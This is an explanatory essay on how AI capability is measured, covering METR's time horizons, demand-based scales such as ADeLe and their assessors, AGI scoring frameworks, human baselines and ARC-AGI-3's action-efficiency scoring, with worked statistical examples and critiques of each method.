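METR's time horizon is the most serious attempt to measure AI ability in a unit that people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

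The task suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR pays professionals who average about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four attempts, and that 29% of the tasks have a length assigned by an expert because the timings were missing or unusable. Lengths are least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

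METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The value of β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.69, for example, the odds of success halve every time the task length doubles. A model with a horizon of four hours would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

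GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest, so the 50% figure doesn't mean it has an even chance on every task.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
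| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The higher values are much less exact than they look. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12 after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. METR said at the time that the results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do.

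The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The update added much longer tasks, and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An hour of work that a program can check is evidently not equivalent to an hour that needs a person's judgement.

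### Minutes or doublings

Minutes form a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal units, but they measure the length of tasks, and ability isn't necessarily proportional to that length. Lewis gives the example of the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, this 426-minute step would be larger than all earlier progress combined, from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and few people would say that about one update to an existing model.

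On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the step was 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the earlier 6.2 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Even a fifth may be an overestimate, because the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 alone extends to more than twice its estimated horizon.

Lewis prefers the logarithm mainly because of research on people. The time someone needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes some multiple of the time a more able person takes. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a certain kind of worker. With a different set of workers, every horizon might be twice or half as long, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same.

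The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger workers, a possible bias that remains untested.

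The argument for using minutes as the unit is economic. Employers pay by the hour, so a model that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them. Lewis accepts that this is reasonable but thinks job length and value are only loosely connected, because much real work depends on context and on other people.

Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which systems completed it, and allowed difficulty to follow a curve in log₂(t), where t is the time a human takes, instead of assuming a straight line. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon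 of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their method also gives each system an ability score, as Rasch's model does. They noticed that, after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. The scores matched the method's own corrected horizons less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length.

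So the logarithm is better for comparing how much models have improved, and minutes are better for judging what work someone could give a model. But equal steps on the logarithmic scale are equal in terms of the odds of completing METR's tasks, so Rasch's conditions and Lewis's second link matter here too.

### Tracing a score to a standard

Even an arbitrary unit is useful if everyone measures it in the same way. Metrologists rely on three practices to achieve this.

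Traceability is an unbroken chain of comparisons. An inspector checks a shop's scales against a set of weights, a laboratory checks those weights against better ones, and so on up to a national standard, with a stated error at each step. A reference material is a sample with a certified value, such as blood serum with a known amount of cholesterol, which laboratories use to check their instruments. In a comparison between laboratories, several of them measure the same thing independently and see whether their results agree to within their stated errors. A common test is

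E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and U₁ and U₂ are their 95% margins of error. If one laboratory gets 70 ± 3 and another gets 78 ± 4, E is 8 / 5 = 1.6. A value above 1 means that at least one of them has probably overlooked a source of error.

AI has only parts of this. The closest it has to a comparison between laboratories is two estimates of GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon when the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the first estimate's full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour and the institute used only maths problems.

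Other figures in the same unit differ widely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success. Estimates derived from METR's results were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR values from scores on the Epoch index, which adds error. The companies' tasks were also messier than METR's. Without a shared set of tasks, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models, the tasks or the method.

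A common scale also needs reference points that remain available. Two models fix Epoch AI's scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fixed thermometer scales, but a company can withdraw a model. In January 2026, METR re-estimated horizons with more tasks and with Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute that many other groups use. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, but METR could re-measure only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer public. A model with downloadable weights would make a better reference because any laboratory could keep an identical copy.

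Perrier proposes a general theory of AI measurement. Anyone who reports a measurement would have to declare what they are comparing, what kind of numbers they are using, the rule that assigns the numbers, and which changes to the numbers would leave their meaning intact. Perrier also divides AI systems into five layers, from hardware up to interactions with society. Laboratories can already trace power use in the hardware layer to standard units, but in higher layers they have to infer abilities from behaviour, as psychologists do.

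The fourth declaration would be the most informative one for the Epoch index, because Epoch AI would have to defend the logistic curve to claim that only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. But Perrier's paper is an outline and reports no measurements. Perrier also accepts that a single scale of capability might not exist.

NIST, the national measurement institute of the United States, has started on the procedures. Its tests on blind datasets, statistical methods and draft guidance on benchmarks make results easier to compare, but none of them defines a unit of ability or certifies a reference model. NIST could certify a reference model without defining a unit, by publishing an open model's scores on a fixed set of tasks, with margins of error. Laboratories that got different scores for that model would know to check their methods before drawing conclusions about a new model.

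## Scales based on what a task demands

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon depend on the models or people they are based on, so new models or different workers can change the numbers. An alternative is to rate each question by what it requires, then find the level of demand at which a model starts to fail.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this with 15 language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, 2026). They call their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

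### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics. Each is a guide to rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions for every level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability:

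- Atypicality is how unusual a question is. A low rating warns that the model may have seen something like it in training.
- Volume is the amount of work. Ten easy sums are harder to get all right than one, though none of them needs more than simple arithmetic.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options.

A question can demand a lot of one ability and little or none of another. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. This question may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

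The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from AI conferences in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every question on every rubric, reasoning step by step before giving a level. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions. They removed those that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and those on which two grading models disagreed. That left 16,108 questions with 289,944 ratings.

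To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each rubric, with three people rating each question. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means the ratings are as scattered as random ones, 1 means perfect agreement, and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before they discussed their differences. Agreement between the ratings they settled on and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, and was 0.75 on the worst rubric.

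These figures are good but slightly overstate how reliable the ratings are. If nearly every question should be rated 1 or 2, two raters' scores will always be close, even if they disagree about which questions are harder. The human raters were also authors on the paper, and some lacked the knowledge to judge the most difficult questions.

### From a curve to an ability level

To find a model's ability in one area, such as natural science, Zhou and colleagues sort the questions by how much natural science they demand. They leave out any question that makes a higher demand of another kind, because the model might fail it for that reason. Then they fit the same kind of logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, p = σ(k(a − d)), to the share of questions the model gets right at each level. The demand level is d, the steepness of the curve is k, and the model's ability is a, the level at which it succeeds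 half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on about 3,800 questions, so it should get more than half the questions right at level 4 and a much larger share at level 2.

Llama got 62% of those questions right. If a tester repeated the 699 questions at level 5 another 500 times, Llama's accuracy would drop below 40%, but the curve and the ability would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues use this example to distinguish performance, which depends on the mix of questions, from ability, which should not.

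However, this test is easy to pass because it uses copies of the same questions. A level-5 question in natural science may need no logic or a great deal of it, and new level-5 questions that needed more logic would probably lower the curve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the results depend on how demands are combined in the battery. A model's ability level therefore depends somewhat on the questions, though not on which other models took the test.

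The 15 profiles show that larger models have more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length are better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and modelling minds, although only about 300 questions test that last ability. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only marginally better than the second largest.

### What 20 benchmarks demand

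Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to audit the benchmarks. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions averaged at least 2 on that ability's scale, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at least 1. It was specific if its questions averaged below 2 on the scale for every ability it was not meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks had both high sensitivity and high specificity, and only five were sensitive to any of the abilities they were meant to measure.

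| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention |
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Knowledge of natural and applied sciences |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level maths | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, picking out relevant information |

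This verdict is too harsh on the benchmarks. The cut-offs of 2 and 1 are conventions, and the authors used their own judgement to match each benchmark's claims to scales. A benchmark of uniformly easy questions cannot pass, even if it is a good test for weaker models. A benchmark of hard logic questions would also be unlikely to be specific, because questions that demand a lot of logic usually demand a lot of abstraction too. Still, it is hard to defend calling the Civil Service Examination a test of logic when its questions vary more in the knowledge they need than in the logic.

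### How one model can both reason and fail to reason

Researchers have credited language models with "complex reasoning", and three years later others found them incapable of reasoning that was not trivial. Zhou and colleagues explain how both findings can be right, using a small DeepSeek model, R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B. Its ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. They compared its scores on four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning:

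| Benchmark | Score | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typically 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logic and 0 for abstraction |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GSM8K, but less than OlymMATH Hard |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4 for reasoning, and sometimes 5 |

Someone who tested the model only on GSM8K would conclude that it can reason, while someone who used only OlymMATH Hard would conclude that it can't, because the answer depends on how hard the problems are.

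The model got about 60% on both OlymMATH Easy and GPQA but, judging by the profiles, for different reasons. Better reasoning would help it more on OlymMATH Easy, and more scientific knowledge would help it more on GPQA. Zhou and colleagues add that if the model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but a fall to 1 would lower the score greatly.

The model scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although an ability of about 4.3 might suggest a score closer to 50%. One possible reason is that a question can test several abilities at once. If a question had three independent demands and the model had an even chance of meeting each, it would succeed only 12.5% of the time. The profile explains why the score is low, but calculating the score in advance would also require a rule for combining the demands.

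### Predicting single answers

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a given question. The curve for self-driving car A in the first section was a simple assessor. Zhou and colleagues built an assessor for each language model using a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. They trained each one on the 19 ratings of each question and whether the language model had answered correctly.

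They judged the assessors by two measures. The first is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Suppose the assessor gave 90% and 60% to two questions the model got right, and 70% and 20% to two it got wrong. Of the four possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the assessor ordered three correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

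The second measure is calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Suppose an assessor predicted an 80% chance of success on each of 100 questions, of which the model got 74 right, and a 30% chance on each of another 100, of which it got 34 right. The gaps are 6 and 4 points, so the calibration error is 0.05. An assessor needs to do well on both measures. One that predicted 62.5% for every trip by the six cars in the first section would have no calibration error, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

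Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two rivals that worked from the text of the questions. One was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that they fine-tuned for the purpose. The other was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. These are the average AUROCs, with calibration errors in brackets:

| Questions from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
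|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, but they were better calibrated. Training with the ratings took about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama. When the assessors had never seen the benchmark, the ratings did better than the Llama. The assessor that used word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on these new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned which topics went with success in the old ones.

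The ratings have a weakness with reasoning models that is not visible in the averages. On new benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues report that predictions of GPT-4o's performance had an AUROC of 0.83 with the ratings and 0.74 with Llama. For o1, OpenAI's reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, the figures were 0.71 and 0.70. Predictions based on the ratings were still clearly better calibrated for o1 (0.015 against 0.095), but they were hardly better than Llama's at identifying which questions it would fail.

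Hardy and colleagues' single general factor, described earlier, scored 0.90 on a similar measure with different data. But using it required other models' answers to the same questions, while demand ratings work for a question that no model has attempted.

Further experiments in the 2025 version show where the predictive power comes from:

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
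| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Six of the most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Everything except those three | 0.83 | 0.73 |

An assessor given only how unusual, long and guessable a question was could still predict performance on it fairly well. Adding the ratings of ability and knowledge improved the predictions a good deal, but six ratings did almost as well as all 19. The full set may help explain failures, but the prediction results give little reason to believe there are 18 separate abilities.

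The assessors also predict the chance of success directly from a question's demands, without using the ability levels. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that does use those levels. It turns the gap between each ability and each demand into a probability and takes a kind of average. Its AUROC was 0.76 at best, with a calibration error of 0.11. The assessors' success is therefore better evidence for the demand ratings than for the ability profiles.

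### Are the levels equally spaced?

Zhou and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale, which Miotti's safety factor requires. They want a question at level 6 to demand twice as much as one at level 3. They explain that doubling the demand should halve the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Their own curves are logistic, so the log-odds are k(a − d) and fall by the same amount with each level rather than halving. If ability is 4.3 and k is 1, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, which is far less than half. They reach zero at level 4.3, which could never happen through repeated halving.

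In the rubrics, by contrast, roughly one person in 10 should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues based these proportions on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended them to the other scales as a rule of thumb. They leave proper calibration to future work, which *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) begins by estimating success rates for the world's population.

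*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, uses its own rubrics and spaces the levels differently again. It assumes that each level is about 2.7 times as difficult as the one below, so level 4 is about 7.4 times as difficult as level 2. Prunty and colleagues also say that level 4 on one scale need not equal level 4 on another.

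Because there is so little agreement about the spacing between levels, it is safest to treat them as ordered categories. The assessors' accuracy can't show whether the spacing is right, because a decision tree only sorts questions by whether a rating is above or below some cut-off. If someone renamed levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000, the predictions would be practically the same. The assessors can therefore make predictions without knowing the spacing, but Miotti's safety factor would require it.

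### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to remove bad ones, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable of the 15. Its ratings don't seem to be the reason, because it was also the most predictable for the two rival assessors, which did not use them. The researchers may have contributed to the result by dropping questions on which the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers.

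When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead, it agreed with the human consensus almost as well (0.83), and predictions based on its ratings were about as accurate. Agreement was 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the predictions were moderately worse. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend on the quirks of one model, though all language models may share some errors. For example, they might underrate the demands of tasks that are easy for language models.

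Prunty and colleagues tested this more strictly by comparing two raters from different companies, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 18 new scales. On two of the scales, attention and remembering to do things later, the raters' rankings of the questions were almost unrelated (correlations of 0.09 or less), so the researchers dropped them. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Even on the weaker of those scales, the raters were within one level of each other for at least 74% of questions. Raters can therefore give similar levels and still disagree about which questions are harder, which is the problem with the agreement figures for ADeLe.

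### A low ceiling

ADeLe has very few good questions above level 5. The strongest model tested, a December 2024 version of o1, got 84% of the whole battery right, and the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Any ability score above 5 is therefore an extrapolation. To make the fitted curves fall at high levels, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with no success at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight in each fit, so a score of 6 depends partly on that choice.

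Much stronger models have appeared since then. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second rubric that would divide the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+ and leave the lower levels unchanged. This would also require harder questions and a rater able to judge them. None of the 19,535 questions in the newer battery by Prunty and colleagues reaches level 5 on any of its final scales, and only a small proportion reach level 4.

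### Follow-up studies

Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, used the demand ratings to make testing cheaper. They group a benchmark's questions by their demands, test a model on one question from each group, and use the results to estimate the model's score on the whole benchmark. Their estimates were off by 3.2 points on average with 0.25% of the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, and by 2.9 points with 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. An error of that size matters much more for a model that scores 5% than for one that scores 60%. Unlike earlier methods, which chose their questions using the past results of many other models (319 in one case), this method can be used on a new benchmark straight away. That is useful evidence from a separate team that the ratings capture something real.

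Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to jobs. Questions that demanded one ability often demanded others too, so the researchers merged their 16 remaining scales into eight. They estimated profiles for six AI systems, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six profiles had much the same shape, with strengths in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weaknesses in planning actions and keeping track of objects.

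The researchers also asked 410 workers which abilities mattered most in their jobs, and combined the answers with the profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 work activities, from listening to coding, and Gemini 3 Flash ranked second every time. At the top of the ranking, using eight abilities therefore produced the same order as a single number would have. The scores only compare systems with one another, so they don't give the probability that a system will do a job well.

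A simulation in the same study bears on whether a model's level can be independent of other models. The researchers invented 20 systems with known abilities, generated answers for them and tried to recover the abilities from those answers. When they analysed each system separately, they recovered its relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92) but not its overall level (0.12), because raising every ability in their formula has the same effect as making all the questions easier. When they assumed the same constant for all 20 systems, the correlation for the overall level rose to 0.98.

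Zhou and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining ability as the demand level at which a model succeeds half the time. The drawback is that anything else that lowers success, such as confusing instructions, also lowers the measured ability.

Both groups want to extend the scales from what a system can do to what it tends to do, such as taking risks or giving up early. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings in a study of such tendencies.

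### Predictable AI

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, introduced in the first section, gave this line of research its name. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that where mistakes have serious consequences, developers should value predictability above unpredictable gains in average performance.

Suppose two systems each do 1,000 tasks. System A gets 900 right, and its 100 failures follow no pattern. System B gets 800 right, but all 200 of its failures are among the 250 tasks with a demand above level 3. With system A, a company has to check all 1,000 results or accept the errors. With system B, it can give the 250 harder tasks to people and rely on the system for the other 750.

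People are poor at making such predictions unaided. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance, and other work in which people's predictions became less reliable as systems improved. They also cite an assessor, a small language model, that predicted nearly half of a larger model's failures before that model ran. An AUROC of 0.75 is far from the clean division in the example, but may be enough to decide which answers to check first.

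Demand ratings partly supply the link between general abilities and particular tasks that was missing from Miotti's fourth premise. A regulator could rate the demands of a dangerous task and compare them with a model's profile without asking the model to perform the task. This assumes the model did its best on the battery. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to decide which questions a model should fail, so that its profile looked weak but believable.

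The prediction also works only for a model that has already taken the test. Each assessor learns from one model's successes and failures, so "new tasks" and "new benchmarks" in the results above always mean new questions for a tested model. Zhou and colleagues did train one assessor on all 15 models together, and it predicted about as well as the separate ones. But it identified each model by a label, so it would have no basis for predicting the results of a sixteenth. A developer can rate tasks before a new model is built, but needs the model's answers to plot its curve.

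## Human level, and how far current systems are from it

Zhou and colleagues based their demand levels on rough guesses about how many people could answer each question. Claims that AI has reached "human level" often have a similar weakness, because people differ enormously and those who make the claims seldom say which people they mean.

The puzzle game sp80 is part of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players no instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, of the twelve members of the public who tried the game, two finished all six levels and seven completed two or fewer. An AI system that completed three levels would have beaten most of these players, but it would score at most 29% on the benchmark's official scale, where 100% stands for human performance. The system would be above human level compared with the typical player, but well below it compared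 with the players who finished the game.

Whether a model counts as human level can also depend on how much practice, time and access to tools the people had. The students who learned to repeat 68 and 82 digits had ordinary memories before they practised. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* mentions GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which experts in the relevant field averaged about 70% and the best models scored 85% to 88%. The models therefore outscore a chemist on chemistry questions, and probably outscore the same chemist by more on physics questions. But the scores don't measure how the models compare with a chemist who has a month and a good library.

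The paper also lists common faults in human baselines. Testers recruit whoever is easy to find, give people different questions from the ones they give models, and leave out margins of error.

### One score from ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis. Each ability has a weight of 10% in the total "AGI score".

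| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now old, but the table shows why the total is hard to interpret. It rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, maths and hearing. GPT-5 already has full marks in maths, so that domain can't contribute any more. Storing memories, retrieving them and speed contributed nothing. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% in early 2029, but extending it assumes that these three domains will start to improve just as the others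 run out of points.

An average can also be high when one ability scores zero. Long-term memory storage, for example, is the ability to retain new information from recent experience, such as how a colleague likes reports to be laid out. A system that scored zero on this and full marks on everything else would score 90%, which sounds close to a well-educated adult, even though an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle in most jobs.

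Using the geometric mean instead doesn't solve the problem. It multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. If the forgetful system's memory score rose from 0% to 10%, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 79%, while its ordinary average would rise from 90% to 91%. Neither average shows whether the system could do a particular job, because that depends on how much the job relies on memory and whether written notes can make up for the lack of it. The ten separate results are therefore more useful than any total.

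Hendrycks and colleagues' framework lists tasks but provides no dataset, and it leaves people to assess systems by hand with the best tests available. Two careful assessors might therefore give the same model different scores. Because full marks in maths represent the level of a well-educated adult, a model that proved a theorem no mathematician could prove would still score 10 points there, the same as GPT-5.

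### Percentiles and levels

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing cognition into ten faculties and scoring each separately, without a total score. Eight are building blocks, such as perception, attention, learning and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

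Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. Suppose that people's scores follow a bell curve in every faculty and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5, roughly the figure for human mental tests. Only one person in 11 would be below the median in all ten. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would therefore match only one person in 11 in all ten. Another one in 11 would beat it in all ten, and the other nine in 11 would be better than it in some faculties and worse in others.

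The same paper's highest standard, the 99th percentile in every faculty, is much less ambiguous. At most 10% of people can exceed it in one or more of the ten faculties, so a system that meets it would match or outperform at least 90% of people in all ten.

The profiles published so far describe hypothetical systems, because good tests for several faculties don't exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to create some, offering $200,000 for tests of learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), attention, planning and self-control, and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the results were due on 1 June.

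The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes five levels of ability in each of nine domains, including language, creativity and robotics. Its experts rated the best language models at about level 3 for language and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction, but those ratings are out of date. The scale also mixes human and superhuman abilities. A system at level 5 for language can learn any language on the fly from small datasets, and one at level 5 for social interaction has unlimited social memory. No person meets either standard, so a system's distance from level 5 doesn't show how far it is from human level.

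Even one domain can be too broad to describe with a single level. In problem solving, the OECD's experts rated language models at level 3 for handling problems stated in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve reliably.

### Everyone alive as the standard

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes the broadest reference group, the population of the world. It defines the level of a question as

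L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly, and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each higher level. If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so a language model estimates what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. It is given the question, the success rate in a group that has taken the test, such as 15-year-olds in an international school survey, and a description of that group. It then adjusts for differences in age, schooling and language, and for how much people forget after they leave school.

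In a check of the method, models estimated a full sample's success rates from those of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. The method worked well on ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, where the best model was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school maths and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Estimating rates for the whole world from one sample is also a much larger extrapolation than estimating a full sample's rates from a subgroup.

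The estimates suggest that moving up Zhou and colleagues' levels is a bigger step for some abilities than for others. People who succeed two levels higher are about 290 times rarer for attention but only about 26 times rarer for knowledge. For comprehension, they were hardly any rarer at higher levels. A model that reaches level 4 in both attention and knowledge could therefore be much more exceptional in one than in the other.

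The world's population is a sensible standard for a general scale, but a low one for many practical purposes. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system, for example, wants to know how the system compares with doctors.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns something new, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out what these actions do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked at whether one short program could solve both.

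The Foundation scores a system by how many actions it needs. For each level, it ranks the people who completed that level and takes roughly the median number of actions as the human baseline. The score for the level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%, even though it completed four levels out of five.

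A score of 100% means matching the typical successful player on every level of every game, which most of the people tested could not do. People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline. The tests took place in San Francisco with 458 members of the general public, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one. However, in the 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players finished only 145 times (42%).

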